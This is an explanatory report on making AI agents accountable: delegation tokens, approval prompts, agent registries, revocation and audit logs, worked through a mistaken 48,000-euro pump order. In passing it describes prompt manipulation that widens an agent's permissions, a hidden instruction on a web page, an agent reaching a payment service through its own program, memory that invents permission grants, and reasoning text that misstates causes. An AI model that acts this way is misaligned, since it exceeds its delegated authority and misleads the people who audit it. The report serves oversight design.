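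The company and the payment service would have to agree on what each field means, since the standard provides the structure but no shared vocabulary for tasks. Someone would also have to turn Ana's request into these fields. South and colleagues suggest that a language model could draft the rules for the user to correct and approve. They would base the rules mainly on which files, accounts and services the agent can use, because ordinary software can enforce those limits reliably. They don't think plain-language instructions are reliable enough on their own.

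Surapani and colleagues see this approach as circular because the model that needs limits also writes them. An attacker who manipulates the model may therefore be able to widen its permissions. A separate model could reduce this risk, but Ana would still have to notice if a draft allowed too much.

Transaction Tokens are meant to preserve a request's context as it passes between services inside one organisation. In the draft *Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026), a company's token service would issue a signed token for Ana's request. The token would contain a transaction number, Ana's identity, the purpose and details such as the quantity. Internal services would pass it on unchanged. It would last for minutes at most and could not permit more than Ana's original token.

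This is slightly awkward for agents, which often work out the details as they go. When Ana makes her request, for example, nobody yet knows who the supplier will be. The draft allows the token service to issue a replacement with additional details, as long as it keeps the same person and transaction number and doesn't widen the permission, but warns that replacing tokens can defeat their purpose. *Transaction Tokens For Agents*, an April 2026 proposal, would add separate fields for the agent and for the person or system that set it to work.

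The payment service couldn't accept the company's transaction token because these tokens are valid only within one organisation's systems. For outside services, Tulshibagwale and colleagues recommend a companion specification that carries identity and permissions between domains. *OAuth Chaining/TxnTok Impl Status* (2026) reported that by June 2026 this specification had been through final approval and was awaiting publication. The Transaction Tokens specification is further behind, as its working group had reached consensus on the draft by August and planned to submit it for final review in December.

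A thief can reuse a transaction token until it expires, although services may notice a repeated transaction number. Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP, RFC 9449), which McGuinness lists among the existing building blocks, protects access tokens better because the agent has to sign a new proof for each request with the private key tied to the token. This would be stronger evidence that the purchasing agent placed Ana's order, but the check would also pass if the agent placed the wrong order.

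### Human approval as evidence

The company could also require Ana to approve each payment. The strength of her approval as evidence that she authorised the payment depends on what she saw. If she was only asked whether the agent could continue, her click would hardly show that she had agreed to this supplier.

Surapani and colleagues recommend prompts that show the action, the service, the details of the request, the information that influenced it and the permission the agent is using. The user should be able to approve the action once, narrow it, edit it or refuse it. For the pumps, Ana would have seen the supplier's name, where that name came from and the price of 48,000 euros, and she might well have caught the mistake.

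A person approving an agent's actions would be less likely to notice a problem in the fortieth prompt of the day than in the first. In their post for NIST, Fisher and Galluzzo compare this to attacks in which criminals send someone login requests until the person approves one to make them stop. An agent that asks too often can train people to click "allow" without reading. The log would then contain an approval for every action but provide very little evidence of what anyone had decided.

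Asking a person less often also has risks, because the company has to predict which actions matter, and South and colleagues note that a system that misjudges this may let a critical action through without asking. Surapani and colleagues suggest letting agents do low-risk reading with narrow permissions, having services check medium-risk actions automatically, and asking a person about payments, deletions, external messages and changes to permissions. A company that makes hundreds of small purchases a day would probably also need a payment threshold, as in the Coalition's example, where the agent makes low-value payments by itself but needs further approval for larger ones.

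Some agents can also ask the user for more information during a task. Fisher and Galluzzo warn that an agent could use this to request a password, which would again leave the company with an agent impersonating a user.

Surapani and colleagues distinguish proof that someone used a private key from proof that a person understood and intended the result. Cryptography can provide the first fairly reliably but not the second, because the user approves a general request and a model then decides which specific actions to take. South and colleagues therefore claim too much when they say that the user's signature on a delegation token should ensure that the user knowingly granted the permissions.

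The signature doesn't prove that Ana used the key. A colleague might have used her unlocked computer, or an agent running under her account might have had access to the key. Ordinary token exchange provides even weaker evidence in a dispute between Ana and her employer, because the company's own server issued the token that identifies the agent as acting for her.

Adding signatures doesn't prove that a person intended an agent's action. The Human Delegation Provenance protocol records a person's authorisation at the start of a session and adds a signed entry each time one agent delegates to another. This record can link a payment to the person through a chain of keys, but it can't show that they meant to buy from that supplier. Surapani and colleagues identify two ways to narrow this gap: ask a person to confirm consequential actions, or prove formally that an action falls within the original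 instruction. Formal proof is a long way off for requests in ordinary language. For now, a company that relies on confirmation should keep a copy of exactly what the person saw when they approved the action.

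## Tracking an agent from registration to retirement

Ana may not notice the wrong order until an invoice arrives weeks later. By then the vendor may have moved the purchasing agent to a new model, or the company may have replaced the agent. To find out the agent's state on the day of the order, investigators need an agent registry, the authoritative list of an organisation's agents with their owners, versions, rights and status. The registry also has to keep each agent's past entries, because the current entry describes only the agent as it is now.

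### What an entry contains

An entry for the purchasing agent might look like this:

| Field | Entry | Why investigators need it |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | `purchasing-agent` | It matches the name in tokens and logs |
| Accountable owner | Head of purchasing; purchasing systems team as backup | They can explain the agent's set-up and suspend it |
| Purpose | Finds suppliers and orders spare parts | It helps to show whether a use was outside what the company intended |
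| Model version | The name the company requested and the name the provider reports | Either can change |
| Instruction version | A hash and a link to the stored text | The text may have changed since the order |
| Tools | Supplier search, order database, payment service | Each keeps records of its own |
| Rights | A link to the policy in force | It shows what the agent was allowed to spend |
| Status | Active since 3 March, valid until 31 December | It shows whether the agent should have been running |

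Ana only uses the agent and the vendor only supplies it, so neither is the owner. The Coalition for Secure AI would add a risk tier and a list of the identities that running copies of the agent may use. With that list, someone who finds a certificate in a log can trace it to the right entry.

It is less clear whether an agent's rights belong in the registry. Kushwaha (2026) proposes a standard agent record in *SCIM Agent Governance Extension*, but leaves out tool permissions because he thinks they belong in the systems that enforce them. He is particularly wary of lists of forbidden actions, which give false assurance because they are never complete. A copy of the agent's rights would also go out of date whenever someone changed the rights themselves. A link to the company's policies avoids this, provided the company keeps old versions, as the Coalition recommends. Ana's investigators could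 then look up the spending limit that applied on the day of the order.

### States and the events between them

Kushwaha takes most of his states from ISO/IEC 24760-1, an international standard on identity management. An agent is first "established", meaning it has a record but can't yet log in. It then becomes active, and people can suspend it, reinstate it and eventually archive it. For each change of state, the system holding the record must store the time and who started the change. Recording the reason is optional in his proposal, but a company should probably require it, since "suspended" alone doesn't show whether the agent was stopped for a holiday shutdown or for suspected fraud.

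| Transition | What to record |
|---|---|
| New to registered | Who requested and approved the agent, its owner, purpose and first versions |
| Registered to active | The checks it passed, who activated it and the first credentials it received |
| Active to changed, then back to active | The old and new versions, who made the change, any test results and whether the agent kept its rights |
| Active to suspended | Who suspended it, when and why, and which tokens they cancelled |
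| Suspended to active | Who reinstated it and what they had resolved |
| Any state to retired | The reason, when each credential stopped working, where the logs are and which agent took over |

Kushwaha does not include a "changed" state. A change can be an event in an active agent's history, but a separate state is useful when someone has to review the new version before it can make payments.

He also adds a state called "quarantined" for agents under investigation. Services must block all of a quarantined agent's access, and nobody may edit its record except to move it to another state. An ordinary suspension doesn't protect the record this way. Quarantine would be the right choice after Ana's report, because a helpful colleague might otherwise correct the agent's instructions before anyone had examined them.

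### When a supplier changes the model

The company doesn't control every change to its agent. Staufer and colleagues found that most of the 30 agents in their index rely mainly on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, and that only the leading AI companies and Chinese developers run their own models. HubSpot's Breeze, a business product, automatically selects among OpenAI's models. The developer and the deployer each control only part of such an agent, and neither can see everything the other has contributed.

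The company might learn of a new model from the supplier's notice, or because the model name in responses no longer matches the registry. Software can compare the names on every call and record a change event when they differ. The event should include both names, the supplier's stated switch date, and the time of the first response under the new name. That time is the most useful for Ana's case, since a change announced on Friday may not reach her company's account until Tuesday.

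This comparison fails if the supplier alters the model without renaming it. The company could run a fixed set of purchasing tasks every week and look for changes in the results, but that would at best narrow the date of the change to a week. A contract requiring notice of changes would help more, if the supplier agrees to one.

If the company runs the model itself, it can require a signed manifest for the model as well as the code. Under the policy the Coalition describes, a missing or mismatched manifest immediately blocks the agent's high-impact actions and starts revocation.

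### What SCIM contributes

The company's registry doesn't automatically update the payment service, which has its own list of accounts. The System for Cross-domain Identity Management (SCIM) is a standard that lets one system create, update and remove identity records in another. An employer's directory can use it to open accounts in many services when an employee joins, and to close them all when she leaves. In their concept paper for NIST, Booth and colleagues consider using SCIM for agents in the same way, but note that it doesn't provide authentication or authorisation.

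*AI Agent Resource Extension for the System for Cross-domain Identity Management (SCIM)* (Wahl, Zollner and colleagues, 2026) proposes a record for agents. SCIM's original records describe people, with fields such as job title. The agent record must have a unique name, a display name and a marker showing whether the agent is active. Services can add agents to groups, which may carry access rights. An owner is optional, and the draft's example, an agent for tour guides, has none. A company that wants someone to be responsible for every agent will therefore need its own rule requiring an owner.

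With such a record, the company could register the purchasing agent once and have its directory create matching entries at the payment service and the supplier database. If it later suspended the agent, the directory would mark all the entries inactive. Services that check for changes only periodically would learn of the suspension late. A May 2026 standard, *System for Cross-Domain Identity Management (SCIM) Profile for Security Event Tokens (SETs)* (Hunt, Cam-Winget and colleagues, 2026), defines messages that report such changes as they happen. Each service decides what to do with a message, and the parties have to agree on what "deactivated" means. Ana's company should ask the payment service in advance whether deactivation cancels existing tokens or only prevents new logins.

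The schema for agent records is still unsettled. The IETF's *SCIM Agentic Schema Draft Consolidation Progress* (2026), a set of slides from a March meeting, describes work to combine two competing drafts. One of them, *SCIM Agents and Agentic Applications Extension* by Abbey and Cohen (2025), expired in April. Wahl and colleagues published theirs in June, and it will expire on 7 December unless they renew it. Kushwaha's proposal builds on their draft and is also only an individual submission.

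In August 2026 Douglas Cossa, the chief information officer of the US intelligence community, said that its agencies had no unified way to identify AI agents. According to Breaking Defense's *Agentic AI turning Zero Trust cybersecurity ‘on its head’* (2026), each agent needs what amounts to a digital birth certificate. Cossa's office planned to start testing tools in the autumn. He said that the agencies had previously given users and devices as little access as possible, but were now giving agents everything they needed to work independently. He said this could only succeed with a common identity system.

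### Agents that nobody registered

A registry lists only the agents that someone has added. The Cloud Security Alliance's *The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments* describes how other agents arrive as plugins, workflows built without code, new features in existing software, or quick scripts that gain access to several systems. One of Ana's colleagues could connect a chatbot to the department's supplier emails in an afternoon without thinking of it as deploying an agent.

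The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) surveyed 418 IT and security professionals in January 2026. In the previous year, 82% had discovered agents they hadn't known about, and 41% had done so more than once. Yet 68% were highly confident that they could see their agents. The Alliance considers these results contradictory, and at least half of the respondents must have reported both unknown agents and high confidence. But an organisation that searches carefully will also discover more agents, so some of that confidence may be justified.

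The exact percentages may be unreliable because Token Security, which sells software for discovering and controlling agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions.

A company can make unregistered agents easier to find by issuing credentials only to registered ones. Unregistered agents then have to use a person's login or an old key, and administrators can look for accounts that don't behave like a person's, such as those that make requests all night. As a first step, the Coalition recommends finding and registering agents and ending the use of shared accounts. It recommends adding automatic discovery later so that gaps in registration don't return.

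When a company finds an unregistered agent, it should record both the date of discovery and the earliest sign of activity. If someone enters the agent as though it had always been registered, investigators may wrongly assume that the company had been supervising it.

### Agents whose owner has left

When an employee leaves, the company usually closes her accounts, but an agent with its own credentials can keep running. If the head of purchasing left, the purchasing agent might keep placing orders with nobody responsible for checking its instructions.

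The company could make a team the agent's owner, which both SCIM proposals allow, but then each member may assume someone else is watching it. A named person with a team as backup seems better. The personnel system could alert the team when that person leaves, and the registry could suspend the agent if nobody accepts responsibility within, say, two weeks. Suspending the agent immediately might stop the company from buying parts it urgently needs.

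An expiry date provides a second safeguard. Under Kushwaha's proposal, services should treat an agent as suspended after its expiry date, even if its stored status is still "active". A forgotten agent would eventually stop because nobody renewed it. Administrators can also search for agents that are past their expiry date but still marked active.

If Ana left, the agent would still have an owner, but the company should cancel any permission she had delegated to it.

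### Sub-agents created during a run

The supplier-search sub-agent does the same job every day and has its own access to the supplier database, so it should have its own registry entry. Other sub-agents may exist for only a few seconds. If the purchasing agent started 50 copies of a small program to compare catalogues, 50 separate entries would add little, and the company could record the copies under the purchasing agent instead. That record should still give each copy's instance identifier, start and end times, task and rights.

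Registering every agent could also cause technical problems. Hunt and colleagues warn that SCIM groups with more than a few thousand members can change so often that services lose some of the messages about the changes. A company whose agents constantly joined and left a group might have the same problem.

If sub-agents share their parent's credentials, outside services can't tell them apart. The Coalition accepts a shared account with a group marker for a "crew" of agents that work together, but this makes it harder to find which agent returned the wrong supplier. A reasonable rule would be to register a sub-agent separately if it persists between runs, has rights its parent doesn't use, or can take an action that is hard to undo.

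Kushwaha adds that a sub-agent shouldn't receive broader authority than its parent agent unless the company explicitly allows this and audits the decision. Otherwise an agent that can't make payments could create one that can. Listing the parent as an owner in the sub-agent's record also helps administrators find the sub-agents they need to stop along with the parent when something goes wrong.

### Revoking an agent's access

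If the purchasing agent started sending more orders to the wrong supplier, the company would need to cut off its access in a sensible order:

1. **Block new credentials.** Quarantine the agent in the registry and make sure the authorisation server refuses to give it new tokens. Otherwise it can replace each one that somebody cancels.
2. **Stop the running copies.** This ends the agent's own actions, but not those of a thief who has copied its token.
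3. **Cancel existing credentials.** Revoke its tokens, sessions and certificates, then any that sub-agents obtained through it. The Coalition suggests a central revocation service or messages that reach every system in the chain.
4. **Notify outside services.** The payment service may have its own open session with the agent.
5. **Check that it worked.** Try an old token at each service and record when the service first refuses it.

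The second step depends on the product. Staufer and colleagues found documented ways to pause or stop 20 of their 30 agents. For four agents that act on their own, including HubSpot's Breeze and IBM's watsonx, they found no documented way to pause or stop them. Some business platforms only let customers stop all their agents at once or withdraw the whole deployment. Undocumented or newer controls may exist.

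Revocation also takes time. Let *d* be the delay in seconds before the authorisation server stops issuing tokens to the agent, *T* the remaining life of the agent's last token at that point, and *r* the number of actions per second. If services check tokens only for expiry, the number of actions after revocation can reach:

*r*(*T* + *d*)

In the worst case, the agent gets a new token just before the server starts refusing it, so *T* is a full token lifetime. At 2 actions per second and a delay of 60 seconds:

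| How services check tokens | Calculation | Possible actions after revocation |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry only, one-hour token | 2 × (3,600 + 60) | 7,320 |
| Expiry only, five-minute token | 2 × (300 + 60) | 720 |
| Each token's current status | 2 × 60 | 120 |

The purchasing agent wouldn't normally place two orders a second, but the rate includes database searches and the actions of every copy that uses the same identity. If the payment service accepted one order a minute, it could accept 61 orders after revocation with a one-hour token and 6 with a five-minute token. At 48,000 euros each, those orders would total about 2.9 million euros and 288,000 euros, respectively.

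With five-minute tokens, each copy of an agent would need 288 tokens a day instead of 24, and a failure of the authorisation server would stop all the agents within about five minutes. Checking the status of every token makes each request depend on that server, so a company could reserve these checks for payments and other actions that are hard to reverse.

Sub-agents can extend the delay. A sub-agent might exchange the purchasing agent's one-hour token just before it expires. If the server then issues a new one-hour token without checking whether the purchasing agent is still active, the work can continue for almost two hours. The server can prevent this by making the new token expire no later than the old one.

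Cutting off an agent immediately may also leave work half finished, such as a payment with no matching entry in the order database. The Coalition allows a short grace period for operations already under way, but favours speed when the risk is high. If fraud is suspected, it would be better to stop the agent at once and have someone sort out the unfinished orders.

### What must outlive the agent

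Organisations seem to take more care when they introduce agents than when they retire them. In the survey that Token Security sponsored, only 21% had a formal process for decommissioning agents. Security Boulevard's *Managing AI Agents Is Not Just a Visibility Issue* (2026) reports that 59% clearly documented their agents' purposes and 68% reviewed permissions, while only about a fifth were confident that they decommissioned agents. Forgotten agents can still have valid credentials long after anyone needs the agents.

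Retirement starts with the same steps as revocation. The company then erases the agent's private keys, so that nobody can sign anything as the agent, and deals with any sensitive data it held. But deleting everything would make it impossible to investigate Ana's order later. The company should keep:

- the agent's logs
- the registry entry and its history, in a form nobody can edit
- the public keys or certificates that verify the agent's signatures, with the dates on which they were valid
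- the old instructions and access policies
- the records of its sub-agents

The public keys are easy to overlook. If the company deletes them along with the private ones, it will still have the signed logs but no way to check the signatures. Short-lived certificates make keeping the public keys harder, because an agent that signs its records with a new key every hour uses 8,760 keys a year for each copy that runs continuously. It may be simpler for a separate logging service to sign the records with a key that changes less often.

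The company shouldn't reuse the identifier either. If its next purchasing agent had the same one, last year's orders might seem to be the new agent's. The ISO standard allows an organisation to restore an archived identity, but Kushwaha's proposal forbids this for agents. He worries that someone could quietly restore the authority an agent had lost for misconduct, and that its past actions would no longer belong to one continuous history. If the company still needs an agent for purchasing, it should register a new one and link the two entries.

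The Coalition wants organisations to be able to tell from their logs which agents were active in a given period and what permissions they had. For the week of Ana's order, investigators would look for every agent created before the end of that week and not retired before it began. They would need the entries of retired agents, but maybe not all the personal details in those entries. Kushwaha suggests removing an owner's personal data when privacy rules require it and keeping the rest of the record.

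## What an audit log has to record

The registry shows which model and instructions the purchasing agent should have been using on the day of Ana's order. To find out what the agent did, the investigators need records that software made while it was working. An ordinary log may contain only lines such as "model called" and "payment sent". If three copies of the agent were running that morning, the investigators couldn't tell which lines belonged to Ana's request. A trace connects the lines by recording which run each step belongs to and where it falls in that run.

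### How a trace is built

A trace follows the agent's loop of model calls and tool calls. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) explains that the scaffold keeps a list of messages, which it sends to the model at each step. The list starts with the agent's instructions, relevant memories, tool descriptions and the user's request, and the scaffold adds each model output and tool result. The user may see only part of this list.

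The scaffold writes a record, which engineers call a span, for each model call and each tool call. A span contains an identifier for the whole run (the trace ID), an identifier for the step (the span ID), the span ID of the step that started it (its parent), and the start and end times. A simplified trace of Ana's order might have eight spans:

| Span | Parent | Operation | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
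| 1 | None | Purchasing agent starts | Ana asks for 40 pumps |
| 2 | 1 | Model call | The model asks for a supplier search |
| 3 | 1 | Sub-agent starts | The supplier-search sub-agent receives the task |
| 4 | 3 | Model call | The sub-agent's model writes a database query |
| 5 | 3 | Tool call | The supplier database returns a list |
| 6 | 3 | Model call | The sub-agent's model picks one name |
| 7 | 1 | Model call | The purchasing agent's model proposes an order |
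| 8 | 1 | Tool call | The payment service accepts the order |

Spans 4, 5 and 6 have span 3 as their parent, so they belong to the supplier search. If the company also stored the text of each step, the investigators could look for the first span in which the wrong supplier's name appears as the choice.

Spans 7 and 8 have the same parent, so parent links alone don't show that the model's proposal in span 7 led to the payment in span 8. A tool-call ID connects the two. The model's output contains an ID for each tool call it proposes, and the scaffold attaches the same ID to the result.

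The trace ID also has to reach other agents. When the purchasing agent calls a sub-agent on another machine, it can send a header in a standard format called W3C Trace Context:

```
traceparent: 00-7c1e0a52d94b4f6e8b3d5a9017f2c6e4-3f82c6d1a90b57e4-01
```

The header's four parts are the format's version, the trace ID, the span ID of the calling step, and a flag that shows whether the caller is recording the trace. The sub-agent copies the trace ID into its own spans and uses the caller's span ID as their parent. If it ignores the header and starts a new trace, the company will have two traces that each look complete, with nothing to connect them.

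An outside payment service may well ignore the header that carries the trace ID, so the purchasing agent should store the order number that the service returns. The two companies can then use that number to match their records. A trace ID also does not prove who sent a request, because anyone who has seen it can copy it.

### OpenTelemetry's names for agents' steps

If every scaffold and logging tool had its own names for these fields, investigators would have to translate between them. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for recording what software does, publishes a shared set of names. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* uses `invoke_agent` for a call to an agent, `execute_tool` for a tool call and `chat` for a model call in a conversation. It also defines fields for the agent's ID, name and version, the model requested, the model that responded, and the number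 of tokens (small pieces of text) that went in and out.

A separate field identifies the conversation. If Ana asked for pumps and then asked in the same chat when they would arrive, the two requests could have different trace IDs but the same conversation ID.

These conventions are still changing. Datadog's *OpenTelemetry News* (2026) reported that OpenTelemetry moved them out of its main collection in June 2026, with version 1.42.0. Boyu Wang's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026) found that their new repository had no official release as of 21 August and still marked them as "Development". By then the conventions also covered planning steps and the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect agents to tools. The MCP conventions include passing on the trace ID, but not every MCP implementation follows them.

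The OpenTelemetry conventions sometimes rename fields between versions. For example, a recent version replaced `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`, according to the database vendor Greptime (2026). OpenTelemetry asks tools built for version 1.36 or earlier to keep producing the old fields unless the user chooses the new ones. Two tools in the same company could therefore use different names for the same thing, and an investigator who searched for one name would miss the other tool's records. The company should store the version of the conventions with each record. It should also inspect some raw records, since a tool can use the right names and still put the wrong kind of data in the fields.

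### Where, what and how to log

A shared vocabulary doesn't determine which events a company should record. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, reviewed 90 studies on agent logs published between 2024 and August 2026. Their initial search found 117 candidates. They excluded papers that mentioned logs only in passing or gave too little detail to compare, and then added recent work by hand. They sort the choices in logging into three groups:

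- **Where to log:** across a whole run, at each call to a model or tool, or where agents and other components communicate.
- **What to log:** the context of the run, inputs and results, measurements such as time and cost, reasoning, and permissions.
- **How to log:** with code inside the agent's software, or by intercepting traffic at its boundary.

They used these criteria to compare sixteen logging systems. At least five record communication between agents or components, three record information about permissions, and two record reasoning. One of the five, ProMCP, follows messages between an agent's software and its tools, so fewer may record messages between agents.

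The comparison leaves out industrial documentation and papers that only introduce a tool, so it describes research systems better than commercial ones. Most of the sixteen systems would help an engineer find out why the agent was slow or expensive, but few would help Ana's investigators establish whether it had permission to pay.

Wang and colleagues found that existing systems record individual calls well but often lose the connections between agents. Even when each agent has a detailed log, investigators may not know which message from one agent led to an action by another. Permissions and reasoning are missing more often than inputs and outputs because software can capture an input automatically, while somebody has to deliberately attach a permission to an action. If nobody recorded the permission at the time, investigators can only guess at it later.

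The survey concludes that more data doesn't necessarily mean better evidence. It suggests testing this by withholding one type of record at a time and seeing which questions investigators can no longer answer.

### A record of the payment

The same test works on a single record. For the payment in Ana's case, span 8 might look like this:

```json
{
  "trace_id": "7c1e0a52d94b4f6e8b3d5a9017f2c6e4",
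  "span_id": "b41f7a90c2d63e58",
  "parent_span_id": "05d9e3c7118ab246",
  "name": "execute_tool create_order",
  "start_time": "2026-12-05T09:01:12.310Z",
  "end_time": "2026-12-05T09:01:13.902Z",
  "attributes": {
    "gen_ai.operation.name": "execute_tool",
    "gen_ai.tool.name": "create_order",
    "gen_ai.tool.call.id": "call_0007",
    "gen_ai.tool.call.arguments": {
      "supplier_id": "S-2291",
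      "item": "replacement pump",
      "quantity": 40,
      "total_eur": 48000
    },
    "gen_ai.tool.call.result": {
      "order_id": "PO-77120",
      "status": "accepted"
    },
    "gen_ai.agent.id": "purchasing-agent",
    "gen_ai.agent.version": "4.2.0",
    "gen_ai.response.model": "example-model-2026-11-20",
    "company.instance_id": "purchasing-agent-copy-3",
    "company.instructions_sha256": "9b1c...e07a",
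    "company.delegation": {
      "user": "ana@company.example",
      "token_id": "dt-58213",
      "scope": "orders:create"
    },
    "company.policy": {
      "version": "payments-17",
      "decision": "allow"
    }
  }
}
```

Field names that start with `gen_ai` come from OpenTelemetry, and the company defined those that start with `company`. OpenTelemetry lists the agent's ID and version among the fields for `invoke_agent`, and the responding model belongs in the record of a model call. Copying all three into the payment record takes a little more space but keeps it useful if the other records go missing.

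| Question | Fields that help to answer it | Missing field that would leave it unanswered |
|---|---|---|
| Which agent placed the order? | Agent ID, instance ID | Instance ID, because all three copies have the same agent ID |
| Which version was running? | Agent version, model, hash of the instructions | Hash of the instructions, because version 4.2.0 ran with both the old and the new text |
| On whose authority did it act? | Delegation, policy | Delegation, because the policy field shows that the company's rules allowed the payment but not whom the agent was acting for |
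| What happened? | Trace, span and parent IDs, times, operation and tool names, tool-call ID, arguments, result | Arguments, because the log would show an accepted order but not the supplier or the amount |

Investigators can sometimes recover a missing field from another system. If the hash were missing, they might be able to work out from the copy's start time which instructions it had loaded. The delegation may be harder to recover, because the authorisation server would need to have kept a record of a token that expired minutes after the order.

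The software that checks permissions should fill in the delegation and policy fields, because an agent can be wrong about its own rights. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers wrote an agent's own log lines back into its history over three rounds, with neutral text added instead in a control. The model that maintained the agent's memory created 171 permission records based only on the agent's own lines, compared with 4 in the control. Most of the resulting failures came from reading a refusal, an order or a request for someone else's decision as a grant of permission.

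The rate of unauthorised actions rose by less than three percentage points, but by the third round the rate of legitimate actions was 14.3 points lower than in the control. Letting the purchasing agent treat its old logs as evidence of its permissions could therefore make it both less safe and less useful.

The company should also record attempts that fail. If the payment service had refused an order for 60,000 euros a minute before accepting Ana's, the investigators would want to know. OpenTelemetry requires a field for the type of error when an operation fails, though a refusal under the company's own policy may need a separate record.

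Logging software usually sends a span when the step ends, so a crash just after the payment could leave an order with no record. For payments, the scaffold can write a short record before it sends the request and complete that record when the response arrives. Anyone who finds an incomplete record would then know to ask the payment service what happened.

### Logging inside the agent and at its boundary

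The payment record above comes from code inside the scaffold, which can link each step to its run, person and instructions. Most of the systems that Wang and colleagues compared work this way. But this code records only what its programmers connected to it. Suppose the purchasing agent has a tool for running short programs and writes one that contacts the payment service directly. The log might then show only that the agent ran a program.

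AgentSight, one of the sixteen systems, monitors the agent from outside its software. It uses eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small monitoring programs in the kernel, the core of the operating system. It observes the agent's exchanges with the model where the software encrypts and decrypts them, and the agent's effects on the computer through the kernel. It could therefore detect the program that the agent started and its connection to the payment service. It works without changes to the scaffold, so an error in the scaffold's logging code wouldn't affect it.

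Monitoring an agent from outside its software can also miss information. If two copies of the purchasing agent contacted the payment service from the same machine at about the same time, it might be hard to tell which connection belonged to Ana's run. OpenTelemetry announced version 1.0.0 of its eBPF tool on 30 October (*Posts in 2026*, 2026). The tool's documentation notes that it can't always recover details specific to an application, and recommends using code inside the software to record business events, which would include Ana's request for the order.

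A company can also send its agents' traffic through a gateway, a server that sits between them and the models or tools they use. Boyu Wang explains in an article on a gateway vendor's website that a gateway can record the models, response times and tokens for all traffic that passes through it. It can't record tools that run on the agent's own machine or calls that bypass it.

| Where the company logs | What it can record well | What it can miss |
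|---|---|---|
| Inside the agent's software | The run, step, instructions, person and permission | Actions by other programs, and tools that nobody connected to the log |
| On the machine, as with AgentSight | Model traffic, new processes, files and connections | Which run and person an action belongs to, and anything on other companies' machines |
| At a gateway | Requests to models and outside tools | Local work, and calls that avoid the gateway |

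The payment service's own log would show whether the money had left the account, while the company's log would show what led the agent to send it. More generally, Chan and colleagues expect deployers' logs to be more useful for understanding how a tool affects an agent's behaviour, and tool providers' logs to reveal more about the effects of the tool itself.

For an agent that can make payments, a company should probably log both inside the agent's scaffold and at a boundary such as a gateway. Wang and colleagues found that few systems do both. Having both logs is useful because they can contradict each other. If the gateway recorded a payment that the scaffold did not, then either the scaffold's logging failed or something else made the payment. With only the scaffold's log, investigators might conclude that no payment had happened. Similarly, one of OpenTelemetry's November posts notes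 that an empty monitoring dashboard can mean either that nothing happened or that a system stopped reporting. Regular test records can help distinguish the two.

### Recorded reasoning

Many models write out some reasoning before they act, but this text may not be the real explanation for an action. A company can store the text only if the provider makes it available. According to Greptime's list, OpenTelemetry added a count of reasoning tokens to its conventions in version 1.41, but the count doesn't include what the model wrote.

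Even the full text is only another output of the model. Suppose the log contains the sentence "I chose this supplier because it was the cheapest on the approved list." The investigators can check the stored search results to see whether the supplier was approved and the cheapest. If either claim is false, so is the stated reason. But even if both are true, the model could still have chosen the supplier because of the new instruction about quick delivery, or because its name came first.

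The recent experiment with written-back logs showed that an agent's memory can contain permissions that nobody gave, though it didn't measure whether reasoning text matched the real cause of a decision. If the purchasing agent relied on a false permission in its memory, its reasoning might refer to Ana's approval and look sensible, even though she had never approved the payment. The investigators would discover this only by comparing the text with the authorisation server's records.

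When a log lacks an agent's reasoning, some tools try to supply it. Watson, one of the systems in the survey, reconstructs possible reasoning from the agent's inputs and outputs. The result can suggest where to look, but Wang and colleagues point out that it is an inference and that the same records can lead to different reconstructions. A company that stores reconstructed reasoning should label it, so that nobody mistakes it for reasoning the agent produced during the run.

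Rerunning the task with one thing changed provides stronger evidence about causes. With the payment service disconnected, the company could remove the instruction about quick delivery and see whether the agent still tends to choose the same supplier. It can do this only if it has kept the original inputs.

### Why the full text matters

Engineers can often reproduce an error in conventional software by entering the same data again, but this is less reliable with agents. *AI Agent Logging* (suzyahyah, 2026) explains that the same input can lead an agent through different steps, and that engineers cannot always reproduce a particular run. Pirch and colleagues found a related problem with skills, which are written descriptions of how to do a task. The same skill can lead to different tool calls depending on the model, the task and the surrounding text.

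Some model services accept a seed, a number that controls the random choices a model makes. OpenTelemetry has a field for recording the seed, but describes requests with the same seed only as "more likely to return same result". An exact repeat also becomes less likely as a run gets longer. If each of 20 model calls independently had a 95% chance of producing the same output again, the chance of repeating the whole run would be 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

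Conditions outside the model also change. A week after Ana's order, the supplier database might return different prices, and the AI company might have withdrawn the model. A full rerun would also repeat the payment, which nobody would want. Even if a rerun chose the right supplier, that wouldn't show that the original search had returned the right one.

An audit log has to record the input and output text of each model call, along with the arguments and results of each tool call. If the log stores only a hash, the original text can't be recovered from it.

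OpenTelemetry makes recording messages and instructions optional and warns that they are likely to contain sensitive information, including personal data. This default makes sense for routine monitoring. But if Ana's company left it unchanged, its log might show how long each model call took and how many tokens it used, but not which supplier the sub-agent recommended. The company could keep the messages and instructions in a separate store with stricter access and put only a reference to them in the trace.

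The conventions also allow software to shorten long messages. If a supplier's web page contained a hidden instruction in its last paragraph, a log that kept only the first 2,000 characters might lose the most important evidence. When software shortens a message, it should record the original length and a hash of the full text, so investigators at least know that text is missing.

### How much to store

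Chan and colleagues describe logs that contain only summaries or samples of what an agent did. Sampling is common in performance monitoring because a small share of requests can show whether a service is slow. It is a poor choice for payments. If the company kept a random 10% of its traces, there would be a 90% chance that it had none for Ana's order.

Full logging can take much more space than summaries because of how the agent's loop works. The scaffold sends the whole list of messages with every model call, so a log that stores every input in full contains the early messages many times. Let *s* be the size of the starting messages, *d* the amount of new text at each step, and *n* the number of steps. If the log stores the full input and the new text at every step, the text takes up:

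*ns* + *dn*(*n* + 1)/2

If it stores each message only once, the text takes up:

*s* + *nd*

Suppose an average run has 20 steps, each with one model call and one tool call. The starting messages take up 32 kilobytes (KB), and each step adds 4 KB. The company also keeps a 1 KB record of each call without its text, which comes to 40 KB per run. With 1,000 runs a day:

| Level of detail | Per run | Per year |
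|---|---|---|
| Summary: records without text | 40 KB | 14.6 GB |
| Full: each message once | 40 + 112 = 152 KB | 55.5 GB |
| Full: complete input at every step | 40 + 1,480 = 1,520 KB | 555 GB |

Even 555 GB fits on one ordinary disk, so storage space is a weak reason to leave out the text of payment runs. Privacy is a better reason to limit what the company keeps.

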